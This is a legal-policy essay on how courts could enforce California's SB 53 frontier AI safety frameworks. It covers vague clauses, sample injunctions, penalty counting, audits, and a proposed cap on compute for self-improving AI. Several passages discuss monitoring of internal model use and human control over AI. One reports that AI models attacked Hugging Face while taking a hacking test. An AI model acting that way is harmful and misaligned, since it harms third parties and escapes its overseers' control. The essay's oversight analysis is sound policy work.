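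In a case about its misalignment clause, OpenAI would prefer the more demanding test from *General Electric*. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit thought that test belonged in cases where courts defer to an agency's interpretation. A court would not defer to the attorney general's interpretation of a framework, so *Wyndham* is the closer precedent. OpenAI called the clause "ambiguous" on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could foresee that a court might choose the stricter reading, and that is probably enough notice under *Wyndham*. A judge who still felt uneasy could find a breach and set a low penalty.

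### Can a developer call its own words too vague?

Wyndham had to guess what the FTC and the courts would think. OpenAI, by contrast, could ask the people who drafted its framework what they meant and rewrite any sentence that worried it, so it seems odd for a company in that position to complain that it did not understand its own framework.

The developer's best reply is that the state turned these words into law. "Sufficiently minimize" began as a phrase in a voluntary policy, and SB 53 attached a penalty of up to $1 million to language of that kind. The developer can't stay silent, because the act requires a framework to describe how it applies safeguards, and nobody can yet state a safe level of catastrophic risk as a reliable number. The FTC had at least published a guide, whereas *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how detailed frameworks should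 be among the choices California faces as it implements the act. Enforcement could also be arbitrary even if the developer wrote the words, because an attorney general could decide after an accident what "sufficiently" meant.

This reply is right about where the penalty comes from, but it gives developers only a limited excuse. SB 53 lets developers choose the wording, so a company can name the tests it will run and the person who must approve the results, without promising that the risk will be small enough. Since 2026, companies have also written their frameworks knowing about the penalty. A court should therefore enforce a vague clause when no reasonable reader would think the company had complied with it. Releasing a High model with no safeguards at all would be such a case, similar to Wyndham's missing firewalls. The fair-notice objection is much stronger if the company had serious safeguards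 and experts disagree about whether they were sufficient.

A vagueness challenge to SB 53 as a whole would probably fail, because many framework promises are clear, such as Anthropic's to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. The Ninth Circuit noted that vagueness rules are stricter when a law affects speech, but a penalty for skipping a test punishes conduct, even if publishing the framework was speech. xAI has broadly challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its claims include vagueness, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law and criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). By July the case was before the Ninth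 Circuit.

### The order against LabMD

A standard clear enough to support liability can still be too vague for a court order. Dayanim and George (2018), in *11th Circuit to FTC*, recount how an employee of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, installed file-sharing software on her work computer and accidentally exposed a file containing details of about 9,300 patients, including Social Security numbers. Tiversa, a data security company, found the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. When LabMD declined to pay, Tiversa reported it to the FTC.

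An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case because the agency had not proved substantial injury to consumers, but the commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They ordered LabMD to set up and maintain a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD had already stopped operating, but it challenged the order in the Eleventh Circuit and won in 2018.

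In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, so the ruling does not contradict *Wyndham*. He objected to the order because it "does not instruct LabMD to stop committing a specific act or practice", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018). The order told the company to rebuild its whole programme to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

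Tjoflat imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of contempt for disobeying the order. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert testifies that it doesn't. The order never mentions the safeguard, so the judge has no basis in it for choosing between them. If she sides with the FTC, she adds a new requirement to the order at the hearing on whether LabMD broke it. The FTC can then keep returning with more safeguards until the court is managing the business. Contempt also requires clear and convincing evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, reads the ruling to mean that the FTC could never prove unreasonableness to that standard.

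Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* connects the imagined case to a similar one that the FTC had already lost. Bayer was under an order to support its health claims with "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The government sought to have Bayer held in contempt over advertisements for a probiotic, because its expert thought the claims needed rigorous clinical trials. Bayer's experts disagreed, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled for the company because the order had not required such trials. An order requiring an AI developer to carry out "adequate evaluations" would cause the same dispute.

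The FTC could have sought a narrower order against LabMD. An account on Mondaq suggests one requiring the company to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. The agency's later orders were more specific. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, cited the LabMD decision when explaining changes to seven data security orders from 2019. Those orders still required a comprehensive programme, but they added particular safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates. They also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and senior managers to certify compliance every year.

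### Two sample orders

SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, so the attorney general would have to seek an injunction under the UCL. Bonta already wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the request as an order to cease "such risky activities". An order in those words would have the same defect as the order in LabMD.

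Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail the acts it requires or forbids, without referring the reader to another document. California courts have their own rules, but they too refuse to punish someone for disobeying an unclear order, and they generally require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for punitive contempt. Here are two invented orders against a developer that skipped a promised assessment:

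> **Order A.** The defendant shall follow its frontier AI framework.

> **Order B.** The defendant shall not make Model X available outside the company until it has run the twelve hacking tests listed below, with ten attempts at each task and the safety filters switched off, and has published every score on its website.

A federal judge could not properly issue Order A, because the company would have to open another document to learn what the order required. In a California court, Order A would lead to Tjoflat's hearing. If the developer released a model with weak safeguards, experts would argue about whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Order A would not help the judge decide. The developer could also change what the court had ordered, without asking the court, by rewriting its framework. A judge who wants to be able to punish the breach of an exact promise, such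 as a publication date, should write that promise into the order rather than rely on Order A.

To check compliance with Order B, the attorney general would need only the release date, the test logs and a copy of the website. If the developer released Model X on 3 March and published the scores on 20 March, the court would not need an expert to find a breach. If the developer dropped the tests from its framework after the order was made, it would still have to obey the order until a judge changed it. It could reasonably ask for that change, since the framework would no longer contain the promise behind the order.

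Order B does not guarantee a safe model. A developer could run all twelve tests, publish alarming scores and release the model the next day without being in contempt. The tests may also become outdated as models advance, so the judge should let the developer propose replacements for the court to approve. The judge in the San Diego shipyard case accepted a similar limit when he ordered the company to test the water near its yard. Testing could not keep the bay clean by itself, but anyone could tell whether the company had obeyed the order.

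### One violation or 180

The California Legislature capped SB 53's penalty at $1 million per violation but did not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a framework promises real-time monitoring of every model rated High, and a developer releases three such models on the same day without monitoring, then adds it 60 days later. The maximum penalty depends almost entirely on whether a court counts one violation in total, one per model, or one per model per day.

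| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Once for the framework** | 1 | $1 million | Possible under the text, but makes further breaches free |
| **Once per model** | 3 | $3 million | Fits a promise about every model, and California cases on repeated conduct |
| **Once per day** | 60 | $60 million | Nothing in SB 53, though other statutes count this way |
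| **Once per model per day** | 180 | $180 million | Nothing in SB 53, and the weakest case for fair notice |

The developer would argue that it committed only one violation, because the act penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and it has only one framework. But on that reading, a company that had already skipped one safeguard could skip all the others without further penalty, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

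Counting by model is more persuasive because the company owed the monitoring separately for each model. No court has counted violations of a framework, but California courts have often counted violations of the state's consumer laws. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers had allegedly told each customer several lies. The California Supreme Court counted one violation per customer rather than one per lie. In 2022 a state appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by separately counting misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants, even though they were part of the same marketing effort. By analogy, one company-wide decision to omit monitoring would not reduce three violations to one. *Jayhill* could still help a developer, since several missed steps in the same release might count as one violation.

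Counting each day of an SB 53 violation separately has little support. Lawmakers have written daily penalties into other laws, as they did for water permits. According to Wiggin and Dana's *The LabMD Decision Reins in the FTC's Authority*, violating an FTC order could cost up to $41,484 a day in 2018. The UCL, in the same California code as SB 53, sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for intentionally violating an injunction and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. SB 53 has no such provision. Because its penalty depends on severity, a judge can already impose a larger penalty for a 60-day gap than for a one-day gap, up to the cap.

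Fair notice also applies to the size of a penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that principle in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) when it rejected a $2 million punitive award over a repainted car. A company reading "$1 million per violation" would not expect to owe $180 million for one missing safeguard, and a judge can't add a daily penalty that the legislature left out. The attorney general could reasonably argue that $1 million is too little to deter a large frontier developer, since it is at most 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue, but the legislature would have to fix that by changing the statute.

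### What a court could decide before release

A penalty comes too late if the release itself is dangerous. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. The UCL lets a court enjoin someone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the attorney general could seek an injunction before a release that would breach the framework, but only if she knew about the problem beforehand.

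The public report on a new model may come too late to help, because the developer can publish it on the day of release. The Office of Emergency Services may be a better source. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models*, it receives confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries may not mention a missing test, but an employee could. ZwillGen notes that developers are not allowed to stop covered employees from disclosing what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the act.

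Ordinary investigation is too slow to stop an imminent release. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. The California Department of Justice served its subpoena 70 days later. When Attorney General Bonta sued, 118 days after the announcement, he was still complaining that records were missing. If a developer planned to release a model in two weeks, the attorney general would need an insider, a public announcement or an earlier court order requiring advance notice to learn of the plan in time.

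With that evidence, the attorney general could ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. A California judge would consider how likely the state was to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste site, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if a statute specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The attorney general would argue that the presumption applies because the UCL specifically provides for injunctions, and the developer would reply that SB 53 itself provides only for penalties.

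At such a hearing, the judge could sensibly ask the developer for the record of the promised assessment. If the company produced it, the state would usually lose, because a few days is too short to settle a dispute between experts about "sufficient" safeguards. If the company had no record, the judge could delay the release until it had run the tests. A two-week delay for a promised test is much easier to justify than a ban until the model is "safe". For a danger like the July attack, the order would have to cover internal use, since the models involved caused harm before any release.

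The attorney general also has a procedural reason to act early. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that makes a defendant change the existing situation, but usually not one that preserves it. An order blocking a model's release would probably stay in force during an appeal, but an order to withdraw the model even a day after its release would probably be suspended, and the public could keep using it until the appeal ended.

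## What would make compliance easier to judge?

A judge can delay a release over a missing test only if the developer promised to run that test. The developer decides what to promise, and the risk of a lawsuit gives it a reason to promise less. This is the main argument against enforcing frameworks strictly, and any attempt to make compliance easier to judge must address it.

### How the threat of a suit rewards vague wording

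Suppose a developer is deciding what to write about its staff's use of a new model. It could promise to monitor every internal run in real time, or to apply "monitoring appropriate to the risk". It expects to miss some runs in a busy year. Under the exact promise, the attorney general could prove the breach from the company's own logs and might have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Under the loose one, she would need experts to show that the monitoring was inappropriate, and her chance might be 10 per cent. If the penalty were $1 million, the developer's expected penalty would be $800,000 under the exact promise and $100,000 under the loose one. An attorney general with few staff would also tend to sue the company she can beat, so a competitor with looser wording would escape. Lawyers at both companies would see the advantage of loose wording before the next yearly review.

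These chances are invented, and the difference of $700,000 is at most 0.14 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to decide the wording. An injunction could cost far more, as could a finding that injured people can reuse in their own suits. Raising the maximum fine while leaving the drafting to developers would give them more reason to be vague. With a maximum of $100 million, on the same chances, the exact promise would cost $70 million more in expected fines than the loose one.

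### What developers have changed since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The clearest sign of this incentive so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI each designated a separate document for the act and kept a more ambitious policy outside that document. OpenAI's designated framework also omits the clause that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The separate documents could have an innocent explanation, since both companies also use them for other laws. OpenAI (2026) says its framework also addresses the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

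It is harder to blame SB 53 for the promises that developers have weakened, because developers loosen inconvenient promises even without a legal threat. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it did so in its voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started well before Newsom signed the act. His reasons were competition and the pressure that the old policy put on Anthropic's risk assessments. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also came before the act. In 2024, when nobody could have sued under SB 53, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late, relaxed the deadline and concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

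Some promises have become more exact. In April 2026, Meta added its preparedness reports, and Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and made regular briefings to the trust a formal requirement. So far, fear of lawsuits seems to affect which document developers put a promise in more than how they word it. This conclusion is tentative, because a company that had weakened a clause on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to announce it.

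### What pushes the other way

Rules on minimum content make it harder for developers to narrow their frameworks. GovAI points out that when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. Yet Anthropic lists all of these subjects in its description of its SB 53 framework, probably because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. The act also requires developers to state what would trigger an update to the framework and when a modified model needs a new transparency report, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025).

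But these rules specify which subjects a framework must cover without setting how strong its commitments must be, so a developer can cover every subject and still commit to very little. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the act has no standards to ensure that commitments are "up to par" and no mechanism to verify that companies keep them.

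Customers and the public may also reward developers for making firmer promises. A business that sends sensitive data to a model has a reason to want evidence of the developer's safety practices. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. This suggests that a company can care a lot about looking responsible after a public failure. It is weaker evidence that the company will make stricter promises of its own, because a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

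### Promises with an act, a date and a record

The legislature could require every commitment in a framework to name an act, a deadline and a record that shows whether the developer kept the commitment. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit" outside advice. It could instead promise to give two outside laboratories access to each model rated High at least 14 days before release, and to keep their reports. A court would only have to compare the access and release dates and look for the reports.

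The Midas Project has made two accusations against OpenAI, and the second is easier to judge. In February, the group and OpenAI disagreed about what a clause meant. In September, the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss-of-control dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. But if the promise has no deadline, the company can answer that the document is still coming, so the deadline matters as much as the promised act.

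The drawback is that a developer may follow the exact words even when doing so reduces safety. Anthropic's staff used their three extra days in 2024 to improve how they drew out the model's abilities, which the company says made the evaluations better. They also replaced the tasks specified for one evaluation with tasks they considered stronger, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. A strict court could find that both decisions breached the policy, even though both probably improved the testing.

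Anthropic's work towards one of its security standards concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements as a result. But he also recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard required them to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. Clearer wording would have helped the engineers as well as any future judge.

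A sensible version of this rule would let a developer replace a test or extend a deadline if a named official recorded the reason beforehand. A court could check when the official wrote the record, and the developer could adopt a better test and still comply.

### Reasons written down at the time

A developer cannot reduce every decision to taking a specific action by a specific date. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold described in words, for example, will still require judgment. But the law could require the developer to write down its reasons before it acts, so that a court could review the reasoning without having to resolve the scientific questions.

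American courts already review government agencies this way. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal auto safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held the decision unlawful partly because the agency had not explained why it hadn't simply required airbags. The Court did not decide whether airbags were worth their cost. Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later.

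A judge reviewing a threshold decision could similarly ask whether the right people made it before release, whether they considered the evidence against it, and whether their reasons supported their conclusion. In the case of Claude Opus 4.6, she would ask why Anthropic had followed up only with the five employees whose survey answers suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. She would not have to decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

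The scientific questions may be impossible to settle in time anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show convincingly that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. A judge is unlikely to settle such a question in a few weeks of testimony.

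Anthropic already explains in its Risk Reports why it decided to continue developing and deploying its models. GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. An earlier report on Anthropic's safeguards seems to have influenced later decisions. Karnofsky says that when staff considered changing a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

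Developers might write less candidly if these documents became the main evidence in penalty cases. Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest when their conclusions do not trigger excessive consequences for the company. Lawyers who feared a lawsuit might take over the drafting and remove the doubts that make a report useful. Judges could reduce this danger by treating recorded doubts as a sign of a proper process, and by penalising developers whose records are missing or do not address obvious contrary evidence. They would still have to accept some bad decisions that a developer had explained well.

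### What an audit would add

With a compliance audit, someone would examine these records every year without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo one. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, according to the law firm Cooley. Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor who has suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest specified in the act. The auditor evaluates whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements.

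Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Any investigation by the attorney general would therefore start with a list of known problems. But "substantially complied" is a looser test than compliance. An auditor could reasonably pass a developer that had kept 49 promises and broken one, and a court could still penalise the developer for the broken promise.

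*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an audit of this kind could work. It separates compliance (whether a company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough). It also suggests three levels of ambition for a compliance review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
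|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| **Evidence** | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily practice and technical systems |
| **Method** | Compare conduct with the framework as written | Turn the framework into a short list of checks | Turn it into a detailed list of checks |
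| **Made public** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| **Effect of failure** | No delay | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would give a court almost nothing to use. A detailed list of checks would be much more useful, because whoever wrote it would have to decide what each promise meant and what evidence would show that the developer had kept it. An auditor who couldn't turn a clause into a check would have good reason to ask the developer to rewrite it, which would counteract the developer's incentive to be vague.

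Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because research in other fields finds that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. Employees may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. A review could reassure competitors too, which matters because some developers define acceptable risk based on what others have released. The difficulties include cost, inaccurate findings that create a false sense of security, and employees who censor themselves. Reviewers could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though most third parties are not auditors.

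They do not rank auditors' dependence on their clients among their main challenges, but it may be the most serious problem for a court. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

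Illinois's conflict rules should help, but the developer still hires the auditor. The state could assign auditors itself, as in the Gujarat experiment, but it would have few people to choose from. For example, one contributor to the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California Office of Emergency Services.

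A clean audit should not protect a developer from a lawsuit, because the auditor may have checked only a sample of the records, and a court has to judge the particular promise at issue. A clean audit could still help the developer show that it believed its public statements were accurate. A finding that a test log is missing should count for more than a clean audit, since a judge could infer from an unexplained gap that nobody ran the test. The auditor's opinion that a safeguard was adequate deserves no more weight than any other expert's. In each case the auditor might have to testify, because a report is normally hearsay if its author doesn't appear in court.

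Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. Guiding regulators is largely what the public would want an audit to do. But if developers route their safety discussions through lawyers to keep them confidential, auditors and courts may have fewer useful records.

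California may go further than Illinois. The Assure Act, introduced on 7 December 2026, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An auditor working alongside staff could notice a skipped test before a release rather than months later, but seeing the staff every day would probably make it harder to stay independent of them.

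### Early rulings on disputed clauses

Neither an auditor nor a judge can check a promise until someone decides what it means. Patent courts usually decide what a patent means before trial, following *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996). Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's shop. A jury found that Westview had infringed the patent, but the trial judge overruled the verdict because he read "inventory" as including the clothes themselves, and Westview's system tracked only invoices and money. The Supreme Court held that the judge decides what a patent means, partly so that it would mean the same thing in every case.

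A hearing of this kind would have simplified the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the judge had adopted the Midas Project's reading, the main question left would have been whether OpenAI had deployed the model internally on a large scale, since the company had nearly conceded that its monitoring was inadequate. If she had adopted OpenAI's reading, the parties could have concentrated on whether the model had long-range autonomy. Under either ruling, OpenAI would have known what the same clause required of it for later models.

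A California judge would have less freedom than a patent judge to decide what a clause means, because a jury may have to resolve conflicting evidence about what the drafters meant. She could first order the developer to hand over its drafts and emails about the clause, to find out whether the evidence really conflicts. California courts can also declare what some written documents mean before anyone has breached them. It is unclear whether a framework would qualify, or who besides the attorney general could ask for such a declaration.

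Early rulings are often wrong. Kimberly Moore found in *Markman Eight Years Later* (2005) that the federal appeals court for patents rejected trial judges' readings of about a third of the terms it reviewed. A developer that loses a framework case can also delete the disputed clause the next day, whereas a patent owner can't freely rewrite a patent. The ruling would then apply only to past releases, unless the legislature had required the framework to contain a clause of that kind.

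### Can a court enforce a limit on self-improving AI?

If the state set the limit, the developer would not control its wording. On 7 December 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

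Each month, developers would publish how much computing power they used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, which he did not name, and that the cost of the evaluations was still uncertain. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the wider package as including a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI, which sounds stricter than a cap and a waiting period.

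If the cap worked as intended, a case about it would resemble one about a numeric pollution limit. The attorney general would compare a monthly report with the limit in force that month. Developers can count their chips, record which jobs run on them, and estimate how much computing power a particular activity uses. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

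The hard part is deciding which jobs count as self-improvement. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and may use at most 20 per cent of them for self-improvement. It uses 40,000 to serve customers, 38,000 to train its next model, 15,000 for experiments that AI agents designed, 3,000 to run those agents and 4,000 for safety research. The agents also wrote much of the code for training the next model.

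| What counts as self-improvement | Share of computing power | Within a 20 per cent cap? |
|---|---|---|
| **Running the agents** | 3 per cent | Yes |
| **Running the agents and their experiments** | 18 per cent | Yes |
| **The same, but leaving chips that serve customers out of the total** | 30 per cent | No |
| **Agents, their experiments and training the next model** | 56 per cent | No |

The logs are identical in all four rows, so a court could not choose between the rows from the facts. The legislature or the Office of Emergency Services would have to define the share first. Even a careful definition would leave some disputes. If OpenAI monitored agents that were doing AI research, the company could count the computing power used for monitoring as safety work, and the attorney general could count it as part of the computing power needed for self-improvement.

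The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a federal proposal, would gather information before setting any limit. It would let federal evaluators request developers' own metrics on AI-driven development, including their estimates of work completed without human review and the methods behind them, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That would be a sensible first step, because a limit needs a common method of measurement and developers may currently use several.

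A developer could also stay under the cap without limiting the risk. A cap on a share does not limit the total, so a developer that doubled its chips could double the computing power it used for self-improvement. Better agents could achieve more with the same amount. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, which a cap on self-improvement might not have covered.

### When a precise rule is worth its cost

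CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the bill's restrictions "speed limits". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow also used speed limits, to explain how rules differ from standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what it forbids, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules are harder to write, but standards are harder for courts to apply and for people to follow. Kaplow concluded that rules are better when the same kind of conduct happens often, because lawmakers do the work once and everyone benefits each time.

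If a good rule cost $3 million more to write than a standard but made each dispute $500,000 cheaper to resolve, it would recover the extra cost after six disputes, or sooner if it also saved developers money on legal advice. On this reasoning, lawmakers should write rules for steps that recur with every release, such as keeping test logs, recording who approved a decision and publishing reports on time. A standard is better suited to judging whether safeguards are sufficient for a new kind of model, because that question may arise only once in the same form. Written reasons would make the standard cheaper to apply.

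The computing cap is a less clear case. Five developers filing monthly would produce 60 reports a year, enough to justify a definition that takes a lot of work to draft. But if AI research changed so quickly that officials had to rewrite the definition every few months, they would repeat that work each time and lose much of the advantage.

Safety frameworks differ from Kaplow's examples because the company that must obey the text also writes it. A legislature has some reason to care about the courts and citizens who must make sense of a vague law, whereas a developer that writes a vague promise saves itself the work of being exact and becomes harder to sue. Kaplow noted that court decisions can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, since later cases follow earlier ones, but a developer can interrupt that process by rewriting the clause.

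These differences strengthen the case for having the legislature write the procedural rules itself. It could require logs, dated reasons and independently assigned auditors, and leave developers to choose their thresholds and safeguards, because those technical questions need flexibility. Developers could then no longer avoid a lawsuit by keeping records too vague to check.
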